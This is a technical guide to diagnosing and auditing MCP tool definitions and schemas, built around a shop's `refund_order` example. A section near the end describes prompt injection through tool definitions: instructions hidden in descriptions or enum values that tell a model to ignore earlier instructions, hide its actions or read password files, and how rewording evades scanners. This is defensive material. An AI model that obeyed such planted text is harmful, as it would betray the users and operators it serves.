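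A tool can also disappear for reasons unrelated to its schema. MintMCP's *MCP client fixes and known issues* lists two such reasons in Claude's apps. Claude limits tool names to 64 characters, half of MCP's recommended maximum, and rejects the connection if any name is longer. Since July 2026, Claude has also intermittently cut the combined list of tools from all custom connectors to 256. If refreshing brings the missing tools back for a while, or if the total is exactly 256, the cap is a more likely cause than a bad definition. The client's log may show whether an `x-mcp-header` field was the cause.

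### The arguments arrive in the wrong form

gogakoreli, in *fix*, a change proposed for MCP's TypeScript kit in February 2026, describes a tool with a parameter called `parent`. Its value should have been an object containing a database ID. The call instead contained the object as text inside quotation marks, and the server rejected it with "expected object, received string". gogakoreli blames `$ref`, arguing that a model cannot follow the reference and so treats the parameter as untyped. The failure had appeared in two clients, Claude Code and Kiro CLI, and a recent change to the kit had made `$ref` more common in the schemas it generated.

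A later experiment suggests a narrower cause. *MCP Tool Arguments Arrive as Strings?*, a post by Mercer on the blog of a company that sells tool integrations, describes a July 2026 report on Claude Code in which only the parameter's schema changed. Integers, objects, unions and references to typed definitions all came through correctly. Arguments arrived as strings instead of the intended type only when the schema was `{}`, which accepts any value.

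The two accounts are consistent if the references in the earlier failures pointed to definitions that had been removed. The Copilot agent in VS Code, for instance, appears to have removed `$defs` from schemas before sending them to Claude, which would leave each referenced parameter without a type. A change in Claude Code between February and July may also explain the difference. In either case, a `$ref` in the schema is not enough to diagnose the fault.

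The client can also damage a good schema. According to *MCP tool input schemas are stripped of type/enum/default*, the chat client BoltAI sent the schemas for several parameters to Anthropic's API as `{}`, although the server had given their types. The API accepted these schemas, so the user got no error to explain why the model was guessing.

Other clients appear to convert the values themselves. In *Cursor Auto-Selected Model Stringifies MCP Tool Parameters*, calls to the note-taking service Notion worked when the user chose a model and failed when Cursor chose one. The user suspected that Cursor handled the arguments differently in the two cases. A reply in *MCP tool object parameters are sent as strings; Notion create-pages fails* called this a known issue and suggested choosing a model explicitly. Doing so is a useful test, but it does not establish the cause, because the automatic setting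 may have picked a model that writes worse calls.

To locate the fault, the developer can follow one parameter through five places:

1. The schema in the server's `tools/list` answer
2. The schema in the client's request to the model API
3. The arguments in the model's reply
4. The arguments in the raw `tools/call` message
5. The value that the tool's own code receives

Suppose `amount` reaches the refund code as the text `"20"`. If the schema is already `{}` in the server's response, the server is at fault. If it first becomes `{}` in the request to the model, the client stripped it. If the schema is intact but the model's reply contains `"20"`, the model or its API produced the wrong type. If the reply contains the number 20 but the `tools/call` message contains text, the client converted it. If the value changes only after that message arrives, the server's software probably changed it.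 Mercer recommends testing with harmless values and restarting both the server and the client session after any change to the schema, since a client may keep using the old definition.

### The call succeeds and does the wrong thing

An argument in the wrong form doesn't always cause an error. One server for reading text from images had an option called `add_tokens`, which added raw data to the result. Its developer found that the value `false` was arriving as the string `"false"`. The server was written in Python, which treats any non-empty string as true, so it added the data even though the option was meant to be off.

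When there is no error text, the `tools/call` message is the best evidence. If a customer asks for £20 back on an order, the arguments and the refund together narrow down the cause:

| Arguments in the call | Refund | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| `order_id` only | The whole order | The model overlooked `amount`, misunderstood it or never received it |
| `order_id` and `"amount": 20` | 20 pence | The definition and the code use different units, or the definition gives none |
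| `order_id` and `"amount": 20` | The whole order | The code ignores `amount` |

When an argument is missing, reading the client's request may not be enough, because the model may not see everything the client sent. *Tool arguments of type object are silently dropped from tool definitions* describes a tool with two required parameters, a string `name` and an object `data`. OpenAI's Chat Completions API accepted the definition, but GPT-4o behaved as if only `name` existed. The developer then sent the schema both as a tool definition and as text in the message, and asked the model to list the parameters in each. The model found `data` only in the text. It also reproduced the tool definition without `data`. A model can misreport its own prompt, but the developer had also seen agents miss such parameters in a real project, and Anthropic's models had handled them correctly.

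If the model received the parameter but misused it, the description may be too vague, as in the Yahoo Finance scenario. A developer can check this with the comparison Hasan and colleagues made there, by changing only the definition, asking the same model the same question, and comparing the arguments. Because a model's answers vary, each version of the definition needs several runs. If a clearer description of `amount` makes no difference, the cause is more likely to be the model or the conversation around the call.

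### How often the definition is to blame

Two 2026 studies counted faults in public MCP projects. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) started with 13,555 GitHub repositories that used MCP's Python SDK and kept 279 after removing unpopular and unsuitable ones. A language model picked out the bug reports among the closed issues, and further filtering left 3,282. Automatic clustering, manual checks and a keyword search then identified 407 of these as related to MCP.

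*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults* began with 473 active server repositories in various programming languages. Its researchers chose the 200 with the most fault reports, searched those reports for MCP-related terms, and read the 2,016 that matched. They confirmed 833 as faults that affected a running server.

| | Taraghi and colleagues | *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* |
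|---|---|---|
| Unit of counting | 419 labels; one issue can have several | 833 discussion threads |
| Closest categories to definition faults | Tool discovery and registration: 19 (4.5%)<br>Parameter schemas and types: 14 (3.3%) | Tools: 192 (23.0%)<br>Data and schemas: 147 (17.6%) |
| Combined share | 7.9% | 40.7% |
| Developers surveyed | 41 | 55 |

The combined shares differ mainly because the studies defined their categories differently. The 40.7% includes tools that never finish and results in the wrong format, so it greatly overestimates the share for tool definitions alone. The 7.9% comes from narrower categories, but its denominator includes installation problems and missing software packages, which the other study excluded. The same 33 labels amount to about 1% of all 3,282 bug reports.

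The surveys show that developers recognise these faults, but they had too few respondents to give reliable rates. In the survey by Taraghi and colleagues, 27% of respondents had encountered discovery or registration faults. About 32% of the severity ratings for those faults were "critical", the highest share for any fault type.

Neither study measures how often calls fail, because calculating a failure rate requires the total number of calls, which GitHub issues don't record. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults* warns against treating its counts as estimates for MCP servers in general. It also chose the repositories with the most reports, which makes generalizing from its counts even less safe.

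The counts also over-represent faults that produce an error, because a user whose every request fails has a message to paste into a report. A customer who gets 20 pence instead of £20 may complain to the shop, and the shop may blame the model. The second study found servers that returned well-formed success messages after doing the wrong thing, but its sample could include only cases that someone had noticed and reported. Both studies also searched server repositories, so they would have missed most reports filed with client makers such as BoltAI and Cursor.

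## Auditing a collection of tools for weak descriptions

An audit aims to find incomplete tool definitions before they cause errors, such as giving a customer the wrong refund. Researchers call these weaknesses "description smells", after the "code smells" that programmers look for in software. A smell is a recurring flaw, such as an unexplained parameter, that may mislead the model but doesn't break anything by itself. Two large studies have counted smells in MCP servers.

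### Scoring 856 tools with three models

Hasan and colleagues took 856 tools from 103 MCP servers that earlier benchmark studies had used, and fetched each definition with a `tools/list` request. To decide what a good description contains, they combined Anthropic's guidance with 15 other sources, including tutorials, research articles and Reddit discussions. This gave them six components, each with a matching smell:

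| Component | What the description should give | Smell | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tool does | Unclear purpose | 56% |
| Guidelines | When and how to use it | Missing usage guidelines | 89.3% |
| Limitations | Constraints and cases where it may fail | Unstated limitations | 89.8% |
| Parameter explanation | What each parameter means, beyond its type | Opaque parameters | 84.3% |
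| Length and completeness | At least three or four sentences, and more for a complex tool | Underspecified or incomplete | 79.1% |
| Examples | One or more examples of correct use | Exemplar issues | 77.9% |

Three small models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B) scored each component of each tool description from 1 to 5. For the purpose component, a 5 requires a precise account of the tool's function, behaviour and output. A 3 means a basic explanation without those details, and a 1 means the purpose is unclear or missing. A component has a smell if the mean of the three scores is below 3. The tool `airbnb_search` got 3, 2 and 3 for purpose, a mean of about 2.7, so its purpose counts as unclear even though only one model scored it below 3.

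In total, 97.1% of the tools had at least one smell. The prose version of `refund_order` would also count, because it omits when a refund is appropriate, what limits apply and what the tool returns.

Organisations such as GitHub, PayPal and Microsoft maintained 23 of the servers (the official ones), and the open-source community maintained the other 80. Hasan and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups on any component, though with only 23 official servers, the test could have missed a modest one. Official servers have smells too. For example, PayPal's entire description of `create_invoice` was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

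The three models' scores agreed fairly well. Their intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement, ranged from 0.62 for examples to 0.90 for parameter explanations. Hasan and colleagues chose not to use human raters, arguing that models are the ones that read the descriptions in practice. The agreement suggests that the scores are repeatable, but it doesn't establish that a model will misuse a tool with a low score.

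### Eighteen smells in 10,831 servers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, compared descriptions with source code. They collected 10,831 servers from GitHub and four MCP directories in March 2025 and extracted each tool's description and code. GPT-4o mini listed the problems in each pair and sorted them into categories, adding a new category whenever a problem didn't resemble the existing ones. The researchers then matched the categories to established standards for software documentation. The result was 18 smells in four dimensions:

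| Dimension | Smells and number of cases |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Wrong parameter meaning (3,449), unclear boundaries (1,137), undeclared behaviour (931), non-existent behaviour (572), wrong parameter type (203), inconsistent behaviour (72) |
| Functionality | Repeated tool name (7,894), confusing account of the function (3,572), no trigger conditions (2,972), confusing trigger conditions (1,583) |
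| Information completeness | No description of return values (3,093), no parameter description (1,285), missing side effects (773), no parameter type (14) |
| Conciseness | Irrelevant details (2,904), too many technical terms (467), useless qualifiers (324), repeated account of the function (154) |

Trigger conditions are the circumstances in which the model should use the tool. A description has a "wrong parameter meaning" if, for example, it gives the unit of `amount` as pounds when the code takes pence.

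Wang and colleagues equate the 7,894 repeated names with 73% of servers, but they describe other counts as cases or tools, so dividing those counts by the number of servers gives only a rough rate. They also give no error rate for GPT-4o mini's labels. The list is therefore more useful for showing auditors what to look for than for measuring how common each problem is.

### How the description affects the model's choice of tool

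To find out whether these weaknesses matter, Wang and colleagues changed the descriptions but not the code. For each of ten kinds of server, a model wrote descriptions that differed in how well they met one of the four standards. Every tool had a random identifier, so its name could not influence the choice. GPT-4o mini then chose tools for 100 requests per kind of server, each in a new session. The requests ranged from "Read file." to detailed ones that gave the file's path and the reason for reading it.

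| Dimension | Chosen when done well | Chosen when done badly | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 |
| Information completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 |

All the rates are low, probably because versions of the same tool competed for each request. The eight figures add up to 89%.

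Functionality mattered most for the shortest requests, where the gap was 14.2 points, compared with 9.5 for the most detailed ones. The gap for completeness instead rose from 3.6 points for the shortest requests to 8.3 for the most detailed. The gap for conciseness, 106 selections against 91 in 1,000 requests, could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues report it as significant, but a chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.26. An auditor with limited time should therefore check what a description says about the tool's function and parameters before trimming its length.

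Wang and colleagues also assembled ten groups of five real servers that did the same job, such as managing files or calendars. In each group, they rewrote one server's description to meet all four standards and left the others alone. GPT-4o mini chose the rewritten server for 72% of 1,000 requests, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. The share ranged from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems. But the researchers don't report how often the model chose the same servers before the rewrite, so the gain from rewriting could be more or less than 52 points.

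Both experiments measure which tool the model picks, not whether it then uses the tool correctly. Models can also choose a tool more often without it being better. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* reports that two models used tools with edited descriptions over ten times as often as usual. If the shop has only one refund tool, that tool has little competition. The shop needs the model to fill in `amount` correctly, which neither experiment tested.

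### Why nearly every tool has a smell

The 97.1% figure depends on how Hasan and colleagues define a smelly tool, which needs only one smell out of six. If each smell affected only 10% of tools, independently of the others, 47% of tools would still have at least one. A tool can also count as smelly for lacking good examples, even though removing examples made no significant difference to agents' success in the researchers' own tests. They acknowledge that their threshold of 3 is subjective.

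Different scorers can give very different results even with the same threshold. Glama, a registry of MCP servers, also uses a model to score definitions from 1 to 5 on six dimensions and treats anything below 3 as a smell. Shree, in *Why Most MCP Tools Fail Silently And How to Measure It*, presents results for about 362,000 tools, and they are far better than those for the 856:

| Weakness | The 856 tools | Glama's registry |
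|---|---|---|
| Unclear purpose | 56% | 4.0% |
| Poor guidance on when to use the tool | 89.3% | 44.5% |
| Poorly explained parameters | 84.3% | 14.0% |

The scoring instructions and the tools differ, so the threshold alone can't explain the gap. Glama also doesn't score tools that have no description, which may keep some of the worst cases out of its figures.

These percentages also don't measure how often calls fail, because a smell is a property of the description's text. Models can often work out what a description omits, and most would understand `order_id` without an explanation. When Hasan and colleagues filled in the missing components, agents' task success rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, far less than the share of tools with smells might suggest.

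Smell scores help an auditor decide which definitions to read first. The auditor can start with low-scoring tools that move money or delete data. Using the same scorer and threshold in each audit makes it easier to see whether the definitions have improved.

### Five checks for an audit

An audit should use the definitions that each running server returns to `tools/list`, because its documentation may be out of date. Five checks cover most of the problems:

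| Check | What it could catch in `refund_order` | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Validate the schema | `"required": "order_id"` | Valid schemas that say too little |
| Look for missing types and texts | `amount` with no type or description | Texts that are vague or wrong |
| Compare names across servers | A second `refund_order` on another server | Different names for the same job, such as `issue_refund` |
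| Compare the definition with the code | Code that ignores `amount` | Tools whose code is unavailable, and behaviour that depends on outside services |
| Compare with a stored snapshot | A change from pounds to pence | Changes to the code alone, and faults present from the start |

A short script can find missing types and descriptions. It should flag tools with no description, `{"type": "object"}` schemas without properties, and parameters with no description. It should also flag parameters that have neither a `type` nor another keyword that limits the value, such as `enum` or `$ref`. The script also has to check nested objects. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a survey of 1,470 servers, found schemas up to 20 levels deep, although the median depth was 2, which corresponds to named parameters with some annotation.

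A script can confirm that `amount` has a description, but it would accept "The amount". A person or a model-based scorer has to judge whether the text tells a caller what they need to know, such as which currency and unit to use.

### Duplicate and similar names

Microsoft's researchers launched each server in their survey and found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool. The name `search` appeared on 32 servers, and `get_user` and `execute_query` appeared on 11 each. OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when names collide, while Claude Code adds a prefix to each name.

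The 775 tools are about 6% of the 12,643 whose schemas Microsoft measured, while Wang and colleagues report 73%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Microsoft counted tools instead of servers, removed servers with identical features and looked at a much smaller collection. Neither figure gives the chance of a collision in practice, because two tools called `search` collide only if the same client loads both. An audit should therefore compare the tools that each client will load together.

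Exact matching won't find similar names. Microsoft lists `web_search`, `search_web` and `google_search` among many names for web search tools. If a client has both `refund_order` and `issue_refund`, someone has to read both descriptions and check that they explain when to use each tool.

### Comparing the definition with the code

A tool's behaviour often depends on code in several places. The detector that Shi and colleagues built collects the tool's main function, the project's own functions it calls (up to three levels deep), and sensitive operations such as network requests. A model then answers two opposite questions: whether the tool's definition is consistent with the code, and whether it is inconsistent. If the answers contradict each other, the model reviews the reasons for both and decides.

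The wording of the question makes a large difference. On the 400 hand-checked tools, asking only about consistency caught 47% of the inconsistent ones. Asking only about inconsistency caught all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged were consistent. The full method largely avoided both problems.

Ordinary security scanners found far fewer inconsistent tools than the new detector. Of the 197 inconsistent tools in that sample, the detector flagged 192, Agent Scan (a scanner for AI agents) 50, and the code analyser Semgrep 5. The sample favours the detector, which had already flagged half of it, but the gap was also wide on 280 inconsistencies constructed for the test, where the detector found 263, Agent Scan 69 and Semgrep 12. The detector was weakest on vague descriptions, catching 26 of 40.

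Comparing a tool's description with its code can reveal problems that the definition alone doesn't show. One tool claimed to convert PDF files locally, but its code uploaded them to an outside service. About 8% of servers accounted for 60% of the inconsistent tools, so one bad tool is a good reason to examine the rest of its server. If someone else hosts the server, though, it may not be running the published code.

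An auditor can gather further evidence by calling the tools. Microsoft's open-source program MCP Interviewer uses a model to plan test calls and grade the results. In the survey, 5,983 results had no error flag, but GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of them described errors. Some of these errors may have resulted from missing login details, since many popular servers require authorisation. The shop should run such tests on a copy of its system so that they don't refund real orders.

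### Storing a snapshot of the tool list

An audit covers the definitions as they stood on one day. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, reports that clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. An auditor can't look up the changes in the official MCP registry either. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 72,606 of the registry's version records in August 2026 and found that none contained tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them.

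The auditor therefore has to store a copy of each definition and a fingerprint of it, such as this one in Python:

```python
import hashlib, json

def fingerprint(tool):
    text = json.dumps(tool, sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()
```

Here, `tool` is the whole entry from `tools/list`. Sorting the keys prevents a false alarm when the server merely returns them in a different order. If the fingerprint changes, comparing the two stored definitions shows what happened:

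```diff
- "description": "Partial refund in pounds, e.g. 12.50."
+ "description": "Partial refund in pence, e.g. 1250."
```

Both versions pass schema validation, but a client that kept the old definition would now refund a hundredth of the right amount.

The program must prepare the text the same way each time before fingerprinting it. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) describes a comparison that produced 34 false alarms among 781 records because one program removed surrounding spaces before this step and the other did not.

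Bharti followed the short server descriptions in the official registry for 89 days and found that about 3.3% changed within 30 days. Among servers with more than one published version, Kraishan found that 40.6% had changed silently, for example by rewriting a description or moving to a different web address under the same name. Kraishan's figure is higher partly because it excludes servers with a single version and covers up to a year of changes. Both figures describe registry entries, and neither measures how often tool definitions change. Comparing definitions takes little compute, so a client can check each tool list it fetches against the previous one and hold back any changed tool until someone has reviewed it.

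Bharti also tested whether a registry could save effort by rechecking only the servers that had changed most in the past. Rechecking the top 5% would have caught about 20% of the later description changes among servers already in the registry, and none among newly added servers. Bharti instead recommends rechecking a description whenever its fingerprint changes and periodically checking the full collection.

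A snapshot of a tool's definition can't detect a change in the code behind it. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks, keeping the server versions fixed. Seven tools departed from their recorded responses. To detect such changes, they record a tool's responses to a set of test calls and later repeat some of the calls. This works only if the test calls trigger the changed behaviour and the change affects the response. A version of `refund_order` that secretly copied customers' email addresses elsewhere could still return the expected confirmation.

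### Definitions from unknown servers are untrusted input

The client puts tool definitions into the model's prompt, so whoever writes a definition can also try to give the model instructions. A definition from an unknown server deserves the same caution as an email from a stranger. The main description is the obvious place to hide an instruction, but tool names, parameter names, default values and `enum` options can also hold one.

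An audit should extract all the text from each tool definition, including nested parts of the schema, and show it to the reviewer in full. In `refund_order`, an `enum` of refund reasons should contain short labels such as "damaged" or "late". A reviewer should be suspicious of a whole sentence there, especially one that addresses the model or mentions an unrelated tool.

Automated scanners can help audit a large collection. Kraishan's scanner searches tool descriptions for phrases that tell the model to ignore earlier instructions, hide its actions from the user or read files containing passwords. Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and found 56% correct, but the sample covered seven other kinds of weakness, so it gives no accuracy figure for hidden instructions. An attacker can also evade the scanner by rewording the phrases it searches for. A model used as the scanner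 would catch more variations, but it would have to read the hostile text and might follow the instructions in it.

Shi and colleagues advise clients not to trust tool definitions by default. They recommend vetting tools before showing them to the model, restricting what uncertain tools can access, and asking the user to confirm any action that changes something. For `refund_order`, that confirmation should show the customer's order number and the refund amount from the actual call, not from the tool's description.

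## Deciding how formal an input schema needs to be

An audit may find that `amount` has no unit, or that a refund reason accepts any text. The developer can fix either problem with a clearer sentence in the description or with a stricter schema. Strict schemas take up tokens, and some model APIs reject their keywords, so the developer needs to know what a stricter schema would achieve.

A schema can improve calls by giving the model information and by letting software reject bad values. Prose can give the same information, but a validator can't enforce it. Most experiments on schema strictness mix the two effects, so their results don't directly show how much each contributes.

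### One contract, as prose and as a schema

Sigdel and Baral made the most direct comparison. For each tool, they wrote a contract with its parameters, types, limits and allowed values. From it they generated a prose description, a JSON Schema, and the same schema with detailed error messages that named the faulty field whenever a call broke the contract. The prose listed every required field and allowed value, so it was far more complete than the one-line version of `refund_order`.

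The agent had to diagnose software faults with tools that searched logs, read files and ran tests. It used Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct, a model with only half a billion parameters. Eight tasks, three random seeds, three versions and four step limits (3, 5, 8 and 12) gave 288 runs. Twelve timed out, which left 276 to score.

| Mean per run | Prose | JSON Schema | JSON Schema with detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
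| Invalid calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Execution failures | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Semantic errors | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Total | 6.86 | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| Share of tasks solved | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The schema reduced invalid calls by 31%, but semantic errors more than tripled, and total errors fell by less than 2%. The step limits averaged 7, so nearly every step went wrong in all three versions. The shift from invalid calls to semantic errors is partly a matter of definition. Only a valid call can count as a semantic error, so a model that learns the right format without understanding the task will make semantic errors instead of invalid calls.

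For a tool that moves money, that can be a bad exchange, because validation stops only the malformed calls.

The detailed error messages made no measurable difference. Sigdel and Baral had planned to measure recovery as the share of runs that succeeded despite an invalid call, but no run succeeded, so that measure could not have shown a benefit. The pilot used one tiny model and only eight tasks, so it provides little evidence about how a capable model would respond to either the schema or the messages.

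Results from larger models are mixed. *TSCG* (Sakizli, 2026) compared JSON schemas sent through function calling with the same schemas pasted into the prompt as text. On a set of 43 tools, pasting the schemas lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 90% to 70% and GPT-4o's from 70% to 55%, but raised GPT-5.2's from 82% to 98%. The paper promotes a program that converts schemas into compact text, but these results come from unconverted schemas.

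*Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) also removed JSON from the model's answer. The model read a prose list of tools and wrote YES or NO beside each one. Across ten models, the share of requests with exactly the right tools rose from 69.1% to 87.5%. *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (Somma, Plante and Premji, 2026) repeated the test with 14 models and found a rise from 47.4% to 62.3%. However, two models that almost always failed to produce a structured call accounted for 627 of the 755 errors in the structured condition. GPT-5 gained only 1.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 12.2 points in the original study but lost 33.7 in the replication, where its data was incomplete.

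The YES-or-NO format also made the model consider every tool in turn, which could have helped regardless of JSON. More importantly, none of the tools had parameters, so the two studies provide no evidence that a model would fill in `amount` more accurately from prose.

### Stricter types for categories and dates

Fox (2026), a developer, expected stricter parameter types to make agents more reliable. To test this in *Do stricter MCP tool schemas increase agent reliability?*, she built an MCP tool called `add_expense` and wrote 17 requests, such as "Yesterday I bought a sandwich for $12.50." For each one, she compared the category and date in the model's call with the values she wanted.

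The category parameter had ten options and four schemas. One was a string whose description listed and explained the options. Two used an `enum` without a description, written with different Python features, `Literal` and `Enum`, that produce the same JSON schema. The last combined an `enum` with a description. This table gives the number of requests, out of 17, for which the model called the tool with the expected category:

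| Category schema | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| String with description | 17 | 14 | 15 |
| `enum` from `Literal` | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| `enum` from `Enum` | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| `enum` with description | 17 | 15 | 15 |

The combination came first outright only on GPT-4.1 mini, where it beat the description alone by one request. A gap that small means little, since GPT-4o's scores for the two identical `enum` schemas also differ by one. Adding the description to the `enum` helped more consistently, gaining two or three requests on every model.

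The schema also affected whether GPT-4.1 mini called the tool. With only a description, it made no call for two of the requests and tended to ask a clarifying question instead, despite an instruction in the description not to ask about categories. With both the `enum` and the description, it always called the tool. Always calling the tool suits an expense log, but a shop may prefer that the model ask a question before issuing a refund.

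Some of the category errors came from overlapping categories. Fox had filed a spa treatment under "Health & Fitness", while the two newer models chose "Apparel and Beauty". Her description put "wellness" in the first and "personal care" in the second, so either answer was defensible. An `enum` cannot resolve this overlap because it allows both values.

For the date, Fox tried a plain string, a string with a described format, JSON Schema's `date` format and a regular expression. All four schemas scored 15 of 17 on GPT-4o, 12 on GPT-4.1 mini and 17 on GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-4.1 mini always wrote its dates as YYYY-MM-DD, even with the plain string. Fox suggests that the parameter's name, `expense_date`, and the familiarity of the standard format were enough for the model to format dates correctly. GPT-4.1 mini's five errors were all mistakes in arithmetic, such as going back one Monday for "two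 Mondays ago", which still gives a date that matches the regular expression.

GPT-5.3-Codex's final scores were equally good in two agent frameworks, Pydantic AI and GitHub's Copilot SDK. In an earlier attempt, every date from the Copilot SDK was a day off. Fox suspects that the SDK's default prompt gave the date in UTC rather than her own time zone, a problem that no change to the tool's schema would have fixed.

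### Values the model cannot guess

Fox's models already knew the date format and had a full list of categories in every version. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) examined what happens when the definition leaves out part of the list. One commercial people-search service had a `department` parameter that accepted at least 18 terms, but its description gave only one example, "executive". Twelve models received requests in everyday English, and in all 88 attempts the model sent a term that the service did not recognise. The service returned an empty result instead of an error, as if no such people existed.

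When the researchers put the accepted terms in an `enum` and changed nothing else, failures fell to 0 of 89. This is the strongest result in favour of a stricter schema, but the `enum` both revealed the terms and restricted the model to them. The researchers did not try listing all the terms in prose for that parameter, so the result does not show whether the restriction was necessary. The test also identified failures by empty results, so a valid department that was wrong for the request could have passed.

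Results for two other parameters suggest that listing the accepted terms accounted for most of the improvement. Their descriptions already listed every term, and only 9 of 178 attempts failed. Adding an `enum` lowered that to 1 of 176. Models also handled a language parameter that had no list, because it used standard codes such as `en` and `fr`.

An incomplete list can cause a less visible error. A car-search service described a parameter as "Vehicle condition: used or new", although it also accepted `cpo` for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models sent `used` in all 23 attempts and got plausible listings of the wrong cars. Adding `cpo` in an `enum` solved the problem. In the shop example, a description such as "reason for the refund, e.g. damaged" can lead the model to make up reasons, while "damaged or late" may lead it to label a missing parcel as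 late.

Li, Guo and colleagues also tested enforcement by sending deliberately altered values to services from 27 vendors. They excluded calls where the service interpreted the altered value correctly. Of the rest, all 111 calls produced an error where the schema encoded the limit, but 44 of 61 returned an empty or wrong result without an error where only the prose stated it. Nearly all the errors in the first group came from the validator of Monid, the platform that the researchers used to reach the services and with which they are affiliated. Those errors are unsurprising, since a validator can enforce only what the schema contains. The 44 calls that failed without an error matter more, because they suggest that the services themselves often fail to catch bad values.

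In the *MCP Tool Evaluation Benchmark Report* from Arcade, a company that sells tool infrastructure for agents, all 14 models failed a meeting-scheduling task with a vague tool definition and passed with a descriptive one. Both definitions used plain strings for the date, duration and meeting type, so the result concerns clarity rather than strictness. The benefit of a better definition appears even larger here, but the models had little chance with the vague one because the scoring required formats it never mentioned, such as `PT30M` for 30 minutes.

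### Whether models need stricter schemas or clearer ones

Fox came to think that current models mostly need clarity where something is ambiguous, rather than formal constraints to prevent errors. The evidence supports her view when the goal is to get a capable model to write the right value. Her descriptions helped where the bare `enum` did not, her date constraints changed nothing, and the models in *SilentProbe* mostly used allowed values correctly when the prose listed all of them. Constraints are still worth having because they stop some of the remaining errors before the tool runs.

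Tool names and lists of allowed values can make a schema clear without descriptions. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the definitions of 168 tools in equivalent ways and tested eleven models on 2,748 tasks. The models stayed close to their original scores when every description was removed. In this test, 66% of the parameters had an `enum` and tools had names like `set_thermostat`, so the names and lists already contained most of what the models needed. This may explain the apparent conflict with Fox.

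The division of work between tools mattered more. When the researchers merged all the tools in a domain into one, with an extra parameter to select the operation, success fell by a median of 19 points across nine open-weight models. A shop that combined refunds, cancellations and exchanges into a single `manage_order` tool could lose more accuracy than it would gain by tightening the types.

Parameter names can also mislead. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) offered five models pairs of email tools that differed in one parameter name. When one tool used `to` and the other used `recipient_id`, the models chose the `recipient_id` tool 1–10% of the time. When `receiver` replaced `recipient_id`, they chose that tool 35–51% of the time. The requests gave email addresses, and `recipient_id` suggests some other kind of identifier. The experiment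 measured which tool the models chose, not how they filled it in, but it gives the shop a reason to keep the plain name `customer_email` instead of something like `customer_ref`.

Even a clear, strict schema doesn't guarantee that a value is true. In *System 1 agents*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) gave nine open-weight models 174 requests that omitted a required value. The best configuration responded correctly in only 5.7% of cases, and configurations invented the missing value in up to 62.1%. The agents were not instructed to ask for missing information, and the researchers were promoting an alternative system, so a well-prompted agent may do better. But `required` only ensures that a value is present. If a customer doesn't mention an order number, the model may make one up to complete the call.

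Strict mode has the same limitation. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing a schema did not improve accuracy for two models whose calls were already valid. However, *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) found that enforcing one stopped Llama-3.1-8B from calling the wrong function.

### A rule for each type of parameter

A developer should always make the meaning clear, then add any constraint that is cheap and unlikely to change. If a valid but wrong value could do serious harm, the tool's code or a person also has to check it. The details depend on the type of parameter:

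| Type | Constraint in the schema | What the text should explain | Check outside the schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | String, with a pattern if the format is fixed | Where the value comes from, and to ask if it is missing | Does it refer to the right record? |
| Date | `"format": "date"` | Which event it refers to, and the time zone | Is the date arithmetic right? |
| Category | Complete `enum` | How to choose between similar options | Does the option fit the facts? |
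| Money | Number, with a limit if possible | Currency, unit and the effect of leaving it out | Does it match the request and the order? |
| Free text | String | Its purpose and who will read it | Usually none, unless others will see it |

In `refund_order`, `order_id` is an identifier. The pattern `^A-[0-9]+$` would reject an email address or a bare "1042", but it would accept A-1043 when the customer meant A-1042, so the tool's code has to check that the order belongs to the customer in the conversation. The code also has to check `customer_email`, because a valid address can match several orders. The shop could add a tool that finds the order first. Liu and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which the agent had to look up one value before making the main call. The models that could manage the extra step did at least as well as they did without it.

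`refund_order` doesn't need a date. If the lookup tool had a `purchase_date` field, adding the `date` format would be easy, but it wouldn't help the model work out which date "the Monday before last" refers to. It would be more useful to give the model today's date in the customer's time zone or have the shop's own code do the arithmetic.

A refund reason should be an `enum` that lists every accepted value, with a sentence explaining any that overlap, such as "late" and "missing". It should also include "other", because a closed list can lead a model to choose a value that doesn't fit. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), restricting Qwen2.5-3B to a fixed list of tool names lowered its reliability score from 83.6% to 60.9%. The researchers think the list probably encouraged the model to name a tool even when none was suitable. If staff need more detail, a separate free-text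 note is enough.

`amount` needs the most care. The unit belongs in both the name, for example `amount_pounds`, and the description. A maximum of 500 would catch a £20 refund that the model wrote in pence as 2000, but not a £4 refund written as 400. Anthropic's strict mode doesn't accept `maximum`, so the code should enforce the limit as well. It should also compare the amount with the price of the order.

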